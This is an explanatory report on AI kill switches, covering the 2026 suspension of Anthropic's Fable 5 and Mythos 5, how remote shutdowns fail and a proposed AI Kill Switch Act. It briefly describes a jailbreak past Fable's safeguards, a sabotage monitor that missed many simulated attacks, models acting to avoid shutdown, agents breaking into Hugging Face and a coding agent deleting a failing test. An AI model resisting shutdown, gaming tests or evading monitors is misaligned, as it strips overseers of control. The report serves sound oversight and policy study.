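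Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. CIO Dive reported that a coalition of cybersecurity experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem. This is a strong argument about the bypass itself, because Kimi comes from a Chinese company and withdrawing Fable could not have kept this particular ability from attackers abroad.

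Officials also worried about a better bypass, because someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have Mythos's hacking abilities. The two share one underlying model. Amazon's report convinced officials that such jailbreaks were imminent, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

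Anthropic's tests don't fully address this concern, because they compare weaker models only with what the Amazon researchers obtained. There is no evidence on whether the same technique could have made Fable do something that only Mythos could do, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", but Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. If the mere possibility of a worse jailbreak justified shutting down Fable, it would justify shutting down every model as capable, since nobody knows how to make a model that can't be jailbroken.

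Semafor reported that the shutdown may also have been motivated by a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter. Under its 30-day retention rule, Anthropic should have had records from the whole time the model was public, which it could search for such a group.

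Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor before Amazon's warning. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. But if the Post is right, the bypass was probably the immediate trigger for the order and not its only cause.

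### Whether using a model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific customers. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

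The order could cover foreign nationals inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. Experts disagreed about whether letting someone use a hosted model releases any technology.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights are the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a rule about weights would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might also be controlled if they contained information necessary for developing or using controlled hacking tools. The weakest case is access to the running model, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January, the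 House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

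Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but barred foreign nationals of every country. It had also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but the deemed export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled person can work out its source code with a lot of effort.

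The sceptics have the better argument about ordinary users, who receive answers but not the weights. The government may have had good reasons to want this power, but those reasons don't show that it already had the power. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls and criticised the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

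### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not cover US citizens or lawful permanent residents. Anthropic said it shut them out too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

Anthropic could not have used its existing identity checks to determine which customers the order allowed to use the models. Most users had never completed a check. Those who had might have shown a driving licence, which usually doesn't establish citizenship. Even a foreign passport would not have proved that the order barred its holder, who could be a permanent resident whom the order allowed to use the models.

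Business accounts were even harder to check. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. A check of the company's registration would have identified the customer as American, and the Canadians could have kept using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that customers might have to screen their own employees and contractors, along with any internal tools or agents that pass on requests from foreign staff.

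Forrester argues that Anthropic could have avoided the full suspension if it had already been able to bar non-citizens and prove that its customers could do the same, but acknowledges that this would be very difficult, especially where partners host or resell the model. A narrower system for individual subscribers might have been feasible. Anthropic would still have had to collect proof of nationality from a huge number of people in case the government one day issued such an order. That is a large loss of privacy to avoid a rare outage.

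Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5 because the government could approve its users by name. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off for another five days.

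The shutdown also cut off people who were trying to make the models safer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, lost access midway through its evaluation. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign nationals could bar some of Anthropic's researchers from the model they needed to fix.

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time, and the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

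CyberScoop gave the classifier's success rate as 99.9%. The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters if an attacker keeps trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once if the classifier blocked 99% of attempts, and about a 10% chance if it blocked 99.9%.

The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, objects in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most defenders will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can use open-weight and foreign models instead. She compares the episode to the 1990s, when US export controls on strong encryption led companies to ship weak encryption that criminals could break.

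Her objection is persuasive because it fits Anthropic's account. The company said the bypass had reached only the probably harmless requests in its safety margin and had involved only routine defensive work. If so, the new classifier mostly blocks harmless work, and it is justified only if attackers could have developed the technique into something more dangerous.

Sacks had asked for a fix, which took Anthropic more than two weeks to produce. On the evening of 12 June, withdrawing the model was probably the only one of the government's two options that the company could have carried out in time.

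### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier and wider access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test them. It also said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication. It promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

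More testing before release might not have prevented the June order, because the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A prior agreement on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown would probably have helped more. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

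The order influenced at least one other company. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration, according to Wingrove and Metz.

### What the outage cost customers

Most businesses probably lost little. Forrester and Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) both noted that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses had built it into their products. Anthropic also had an automatic fallback to its older models. Gartner advised companies not to rely on this fallback by default, because another model may behave differently. It recommended choosing a substitute for each task and pausing any task where a drop in quality would be unacceptable.

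Legion LegalTech claimed much greater harm when it sued the government on 23 June, calling the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). "Existential" seems overstated, because the model had been out for three days and the company's developers could still use every older Claude model. Losing a new model could still put a small company behind its competitors.

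Spending data show no general move away from Anthropic. The share of US businesses paying for its products rose by 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, while OpenAI's fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Ramp, a payments company, bases these figures on its own customers' spending. Anthropic's share rose again in July, to 43.5%. Among businesses that spend on AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models also grew, but only from 5.8% in June to 6.1% in July.

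These shares count a business as a customer however little it spends, so they would not fall if a company kept its Claude subscription but moved most of its work elsewhere. Revenue changed somewhat differently. Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Card payments analysed in Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) fit this pattern, with Anthropic retaking the lead from OpenAI in July.

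Fable sold slowly after its return. It accounted for 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models in its first month back, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Price explains the slow sales better than the shutdown does, though the shutdown may have put some buyers off. Fable cost about twice as much as OpenAI's leading model, and analysts and investors told Hammond that political uncertainty mattered less than price and performance.

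Ramp's figures cover only American businesses, which had less reason than foreign ones to fear another order aimed at foreigners. A later article in Lawfare argues that the episode damaged trust among users around the world. The Japanese company Sakana soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

The June losses are also a poor guide to the losses from a later shutdown, because customers will have had more time to build their work around a model. Forrester recommends that companies list every process that depends on a single model and test a replacement before they need it. They should ask their software suppliers to do the same, since a supplier's product can stop working when the model it depends on is shut down.

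## How kill switches and remote disablement fail

A kill switch can work as intended and still cut off the wrong people. In June 2026, for example, Americans also lost access to Fable 5 because of an order about foreign nationals. A kill switch can also shut down too little, act at the wrong time, or cause harm by shutting a system down. AI companies have published few cases of most of these failures, so much of the evidence comes from other technologies.

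| Failure | Case | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops too much | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Staff can stop one account or everyone, with nothing in between | Separate controls for customers, regions and functions |
| Misses a copy or a reseller | Knight Capital's trading servers, 2012 | Nobody has a full list of where the system runs | A current list, and a test request through every route after a stop |
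| Triggers wrongly | OpenAI's mistaken account bans, 2026 | Staff later reverse many stops | A second, independent signal before a large stop |
| Untested or out of date | Cloudflare's kill switch, 2025 | The system has changed since the last drill | A drill for each type of work, repeated after major changes |
| Breaks services that depend on the system | CrowdStrike's update, 2024 | Customers have no substitute | Notice where possible, and tested fallbacks |
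| Leaves work half finished | Knight Capital, 2012 | Nobody knows what a task leaves behind if it stops midway | Safe stopping points and a log of completed steps |
| Someone steals or abuses the switch | Newag's trains in Poland (disputed) | One person can use it, or its conditions are secret | Two approvals for large stops, published conditions |

### Stopping too much

A kill switch stops too much when the smallest thing it can turn off is larger than the source of the harm. For example, if ten programs share an API key and an attacker hijacks one of them, revoking the key stops all ten.

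A provider can prepare by building separate controls for what it is most likely to need to stop. If a model is dangerous only when it can run code, the provider could turn off code execution and still let people use the model for translation. Some controls, such as one based on nationality, are impractical to prepare, but others can use the customer, region, model version and tools in use, which providers usually already record. Staff can work out in advance how many customers each control would cut off, to see where they need a narrower one.

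### Missing a copy

In late July 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital made a mistake on one server that ultimately cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. A technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The setting turned on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

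Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once they added up to the full amount. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. When the market opened on 1 August, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

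Knight also had no procedure for halting the servers when they malfunctioned, although some of its other trading stopped automatically when losses passed a limit. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady pace, they passed the $2 million limit in about a second, too quickly for any person to react. This is a good argument for automatic stops where software can measure the harm directly.

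According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid a $12 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

An AI provider that withdraws a model could miss a machine in the same way, and anyone who checked only the machines on the list would think the stop had worked. A missed copy of a chatbot would only answer the requests that reached it, but a missed agent could keep acting without new requests from a user, much as Knight's server kept producing new orders.

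A provider's list may also leave out resellers. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the platform's users kept accessing Claude through partner companies. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring partners to confirm that they have cut off access and then sending a test request through each of them. It can do little about resellers it doesn't know about, and it can't disable downloaded weights because whoever holds them can remove any lock.

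### Triggering wrongly, or not at all

An automatic kill switch that runs all the time has many chances to fire by mistake. Suppose it checks a model once a minute and wrongly fires once in a million checks. Over a year it makes 525,600 checks, so it has about a 41% chance of wrongly shutting down the model at least once. If a second monitor had to agree, and the two made independent mistakes, this risk would almost disappear. But if each monitor caught 90% of real emergencies, both would catch only 81% of them. An operator could let either monitor pause the work briefly and require both for a full shutdown.

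OpenAI's mistaken account bans in the summer of 2026 are an example of a false trigger in AI. Appeals can be wrongly rejected too, so a provider looking for a faulty trigger should also review a random sample of stops that nobody has appealed.

The monitor that triggers a shutdown can also miss the problem. Anthropic tested an automated monitor for sabotage by its models on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack on each attempt, it would almost certainly have caught all 40 at least once, so the 20 it always missed point to blind spots that more attempts would not fix. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company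 has fixed.

The attacks show that a working switch is not enough, because nobody will use it if the monitor raises no alarm. They were designed for the test, so they don't show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

### A switch nobody has tested

In December 2025, Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites, caused an outage by using a kill switch. To protect customers from the critical React flaw announced that month, it was increasing the amount of each request that its filter could read, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so staff decided to turn it off. According to Cloudflare (2025), they didn't need the tool at the time, and the tool didn't affect customers.

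Cloudflare staff followed the standard procedure for using a kill switch designed to disable faulty filter rules. The switch had worked several times before, but Cloudflare had never used it on a rule that starts a second set of rules. When the switch correctly skipped the second set, later code still tried to read that set's results and failed because there were none. Many websites returned errors for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

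The faulty code had been in Cloudflare's system for years. Each earlier success had shown only that the switch worked on the kinds of rule it had already disabled. Similarly, a provider that has tested its switch only on chatbot requests doesn't know whether it will stop a team of agents. The comparison is closer than most because Cloudflare was using a real kill switch on a very large hosted service. But Cloudflare was not trying to stop an attacker, so it could undo the change. A provider whose switch failed during an attack might have to choose between an outage and letting the attack continue.

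Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly supports kill switches, because operators cope better with surprises when they have more ways to change a running system. That position is reasonable after one bad outcome and several good ones before it.

Cloudflare was rolling out the larger request size gradually, but the kill switch reached its whole network within seconds. Rolling out the switch gradually too would have limited the damage. However, a switch that takes hours to reach every machine is of little use in an emergency.

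One compromise is to stop a few machines first, watch for errors, and then stop the rest. Cloudflare took three minutes to declare an incident even with more than a quarter of its traffic affected, so with similar monitoring the first stage would have to last at least that long. An agent acting once a second could take 180 more actions in that time. Rehearsing the stop in stages beforehand would usually be better, so that operators can stop every machine at once in an emergency.

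On 18 November, another change had spread across Cloudflare's whole network and caused an outage of more than two hours. Cloudflare planned fixes but had not finished them by December. Its *Code Orange* describes the work the company has since completed, including safer ways of changing settings and revised emergency procedures.

### Breaking services that depend on the system

There is no good AI example of this yet, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it. The closest comparison is a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The update was not a kill switch, but it crashed about 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices. Even so, television stations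 went off the air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

CrowdStrike's software compares activity on a computer with patterns that the company sends over the internet. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that tests and early updates had let the 21st field match anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to require a specific match in that field. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

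CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Recovery took much longer because staff generally had to repair each computer by hand. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the computers running the software were back online.

A hosted model should be quicker to restore than the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, because the provider can restore it centrally. Losing a model also removes only one function, whereas the CrowdStrike crash disabled the whole computer. A closer comparison is a model that runs on customers' own machines and depends on a licence check. If a bad update broke the check itself, each customer might have to repair its own machines.

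In both cases, a decision at one company can affect people who have never heard of that company. A patient whose appointment was cancelled probably didn't know that the hospital used CrowdStrike. If a hospital uses a model through another company's product, the model provider may not know about the patient.

CrowdStrike now sends such updates in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. An AI provider can't let customers postpone an emergency stop, but it can ask in advance which customers use the model in ways that affect people's safety, and warn them first. If the reason for withdrawing a model isn't urgent, the provider can give all customers notice.

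### Leaving work half finished

After Knight stopped the orders, it still held about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion in shares it had not meant to sell. It lost $460 million on these positions.

Knight had also made things worse while trying to find the fault. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but the old Power Peg function was still on them. Incoming orders still carried the setting that turned it on, so those servers began sending unwanted orders too.

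Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can leave data incomplete. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database by copying each record and then deleting the original. If someone stops it after 6,000, neither database is complete, and a program that reads only one of them will miss thousands of customers. A safer agent would copy all the records, check the copies, switch the business to the new database and delete the originals last. Someone could then stop it at any point before the deletion and the business would still have a complete set.

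Some tasks can't be arranged this way. An agent paying 500 invoices can't make all the payments at once and then check them, so it needs a record of each completed payment. Otherwise, whoever restarts it may pay some suppliers twice. Knight could at least sell its unwanted shares, but some of an agent's actions can't be reversed.

Operators can look for these problems by stopping a test agent at random moments and checking what it leaves behind. A drill that only measures how quickly the agent stops will miss them.

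### Theft, abuse and interference

In 2022, someone remotely locked farm machines that Russian troops had reportedly taken from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in Ukraine. The troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters would not start, according to a CNN report carried in CTV News' *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. CNN relied on one unnamed contact in the city, but DW reported that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer that made some of the stolen machines, also said the machines had been locked.

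The lock stopped the thieves from using the harvesters at first, but perhaps not permanently. The contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and that they could still sell the machines for parts. Stolen AI chips are similar in that they are expensive, hard to copy and open to attack for as long as the thief has them. The comparison works poorly for model weights, because unlocked weights can be copied.

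In Melitopol, the lock served the dealer's interests, but a supplier could also use a lock against its customers. DW notes that some people worry about farm vehicles being disabled for any reason.

Security researchers in Poland accuse a train manufacturer, Newag, of deliberately blocking its trains. Lower Silesian Railways used 11 of Newag's Impuls trains but had another company, SPS, maintain them. Several trains then developed mysterious faults, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. RailTarget reported that more than half were out of service at one point, and that the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements.

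SPS hired three members of the hacker group Dragon Sector, who spent two months analysing the software. According to 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked*, the trains contained code that stopped them from running if a GPS tracker showed they had spent a certain number of days at an independent repair company's workshop.

Newag denies this. In a statement quoted by Railway Supply, it said its software was "clean" and called the accusation defamatory. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) blames problems in the control systems on unauthorised interference by hackers. But Dragon Sector can't have caused the first failures, because SPS hired the group only after the trains had stopped. According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, the company has also conceded that the hackers did not modify the trains' software.

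RailTarget adds that Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system" that appears nowhere in 20,000 pages of documentation. The public evidence therefore favours the hackers' account. Newag sued SPS and the hackers for almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million). *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the trains' downtime.

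If the accusation is true, Newag used a lock to keep repair work away from a competitor. An AI provider could have a similar motive to cut off a customer that builds a rival product. Experts could examine the trains' software for a lock because the owner had physical possession of the trains, but customers of a hosted model can't inspect the provider's systems. They have to rely on a contract that lists the permitted reasons for cutting off access, and on records that an outsider can check.

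Someone who stole access to a provider's kill switch could cut off thousands of customers at once, though there seems to be no public case of this involving AI. Requiring two people to approve a large shutdown prevents a single stolen login from triggering one, but can cause delay if one of them is asleep. Letting any two people from a larger pool approve it makes delay less likely. If each person independently has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, there is an 81% chance that both members of a particular pair will answer in time, and a more than 99.9% chance that at least two people in a pool of five will.

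A model may also interfere with its own kill switch. In experiments, some models have acted to avoid being shut down, and Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. An agent should therefore have no access to the credentials or settings that control its switch.

### When a hospital tool loses its licence server

Some failures begin with a broken connection, and the designer has to decide in advance whether the system should then keep running (fail open) or stop (fail closed). Suppose a hospital runs a model on its own machines to summarise patients' notes and suggest drug doses. The model needs a new 24-hour licence from the vendor's server every midnight. At 1 am on Saturday, builders cut the hospital's internet cable, and the repair takes 48 hours.

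If the tool fails closed, it stops at midnight on Saturday and stays off for 25 hours. Doctors have to read the full notes and work out doses themselves, perhaps with fewer staff than on a weekday. If the tool fails open, they can use it all weekend. But if the vendor discovers on Sunday that the model suggests dangerous doses for children, it cannot turn the tool off remotely. Someone who stole the machines could also keep the model running indefinitely by keeping them off the network.

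A 72-hour grace period after the licence expired would keep the tool running for the hospital that weekend, but it would also give a thief three extra days of use. The vendor could also let the tool keep summarising notes after the licence expires, since doctors can check the summaries against the originals, but stop it from suggesting doses. The tool should warn staff well before dose suggestions stop, so that they don't find out while treating someone.

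Cloudflare decided to fail open more often after its outages in 2025. If one of its settings files is damaged, its software will log the error and either use an earlier working version or let traffic through without scoring it for threats. For most websites this is sensible, since an outage would certainly harm them and an attack might not come. The choice would have been harder that December, when unfiltered traffic could have included attacks on the React flaw. Cloudflare says some services will probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

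### Planning for the loss of a model

An organisation can't control whether its provider withdraws a model, but it can limit how much of its work would stop. Gartner's *First Take* advises companies to build their systems so that business processes survive if a vendor is forced offline. It responds to a bill introduced in July 2026 that would let the US government slow down or shut down AI models. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world.

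A fallback model only helps if the event that removes the main model doesn't remove the fallback too.

| What the organisation loses | Older model from the same provider | Another provider's hosted model | Open-weight model on its own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model version | Available | Available | Available |
| Its account with the provider | Unavailable | Available | Available |
| All the most capable hosted models | Probably available | Available only if less capable | Available |
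| Its internet connection | Unavailable | Unavailable | Available |

The open-weight model covers the most cases, but it is usually weaker and the organisation has to pay for hardware that may sit idle. For many small companies, an account with a second provider is probably enough. They should test the fallback on perhaps 100 past tasks with known good answers, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. They should also check their usage limits, since other customers will be switching at the same time.

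When a model is shut off, people will have to take over some of its tasks. Suppose the model answers 2,000 customer messages a day, and the six remaining support staff can each answer 60. Together they can handle 360, or 18%, so the company has to decide in advance which messages matter most. Messages about safety and missing payments might come first, while questions about opening hours could get an automatic reply.

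Written instructions may not be enough for people to take over the work of a disabled AI system. McCoy (2026), in *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service*, cites an Uptime Institute survey in which nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years. In 85% of those incidents, staff had not followed the procedure or the procedure was flawed.

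McCoy gives the example of an employee who always checks whether one division's figures are late before sending a monthly report, although the instructions don't mention this check. He recommends having a colleague watch the employee do the work before the company automates it, and then test the revised instructions on a past case. This is good advice, but the colleague will forget the work without practice, so doing some of it by hand every few months would help.

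The organisation should also regularly export its uploaded documents, conversation histories, prompts and settings to storage that the provider doesn't control. If it exports them weekly, it can lose at most a week of these records when it is locked out. If it has fine-tuned a hosted model, it should keep the training examples, because it may not be able to download the resulting model.

Many search systems use a particular model to turn documents into lists of numbers, which can't be compared with another model's numbers. A company that has kept the original documents can rebuild its search system with another model, but one that exported only the numbers may not be able to. Exported conversations need protection, since they may contain customers' private information.

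A company can test the whole plan by turning off its main model for a morning. It should also practise turning the model back on. If staff issue refunds by hand during the outage, they need to record them before restarting any agents, or the agents may refund the same customers again.

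## Who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds

A provider can switch off its own model at any time. No US law was written specifically to let officials order a shutdown, so they used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Several bills would create that power, but they differ on what must go wrong before officials can act and on who can overrule those officials.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

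Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a shutdown bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system through an API or hosted service, if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

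The revenue test could miss new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The law would not have applied to Fable until 2027 at the earliest if officials had to count each model separately, but it would have applied from the first day if they could count revenue from older Claude models. The bill's text doesn't settle this, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

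Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. In writing the detailed rules, DHS would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent services to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

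The text does not require companies to test any of this. It also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency because nobody had tested it might escape a penalty by repairing it in that time. CISA could close this gap by requiring drills in its rules.

### Which events count

DHS could order a shutdown only after one of four kinds of "covered incident":

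- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

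Only the category covering deaths or economic damage requires harm to have occurred. The others are warning signs, and acting on them makes sense because a system that evades its monitors may be harder to stop later. But the wording on unintended goals is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test when its operator wanted the bug fixed has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Read literally, the bill would require the company to report this to DHS within 15 days and would let DHS order a response. The order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown in this case.

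The list fits loss of control much better than misuse. A model that helps a fraudster is usually doing what the fraudster asked, without resisting shutdown or hiding anything from its monitors. If someone jailbroke a model and used it in a cyberattack that did $100 million in damage, officials could argue that the developer had not intended this. That argument would be harder to make about a jailbreak that had not yet hurt anyone. It is also unclear from the text whose intention matters when an operator builds a product for a purpose the developer forbids.

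According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill addresses the Hugging Face breach and the June shutdown, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Probably neither would have qualified under the bill. All four kinds of incident exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

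The Fable 5 bypass is an even weaker case, because Amazon's researchers found it while testing the model and nobody has shown that it caused harm.

Excluding tests is reasonable because a company that had to report every alarming result might look for fewer of them. But the exclusion could end as soon as a system affects someone outside the test. The rule would still exempt ordinary laboratory work, but it would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach.

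### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision, acting through CISA's director and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred.

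A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify the company's compliance, for instance through an audit or inspection, and report to Congress on the incident and its order.

The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. DHS would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours might wait a week from the order for an answer. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days, and the text doesn't require it to wait for DHS first. The text sets no standard of proof and no expiry date for orders. It also gives customers no appeal of their own, so a company like Legion LegalTech would depend on the provider to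 object.

A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would ruin it. Anthropic's annualised revenue in July was $65 billion, or about $178 million a day, and the fine would take only 11% of that. For the largest companies, the more serious threat is probably a court order, which DHS could ask the Attorney General to seek.

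In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, before the members elected in November took their seats in January. If that failed, he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position as part of the new Democratic House's leadership. In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy planned his own bill to require shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senators from both parties expected no quick action on AI. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment".

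### California, Europe and China

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to put a shutdown capability in place before they began training a very large model. Developers would have had to describe the conditions under which they would use it and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so it excluded downloaded copies, which the developer could not shut down. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have needed a way to shut down their customers' work.

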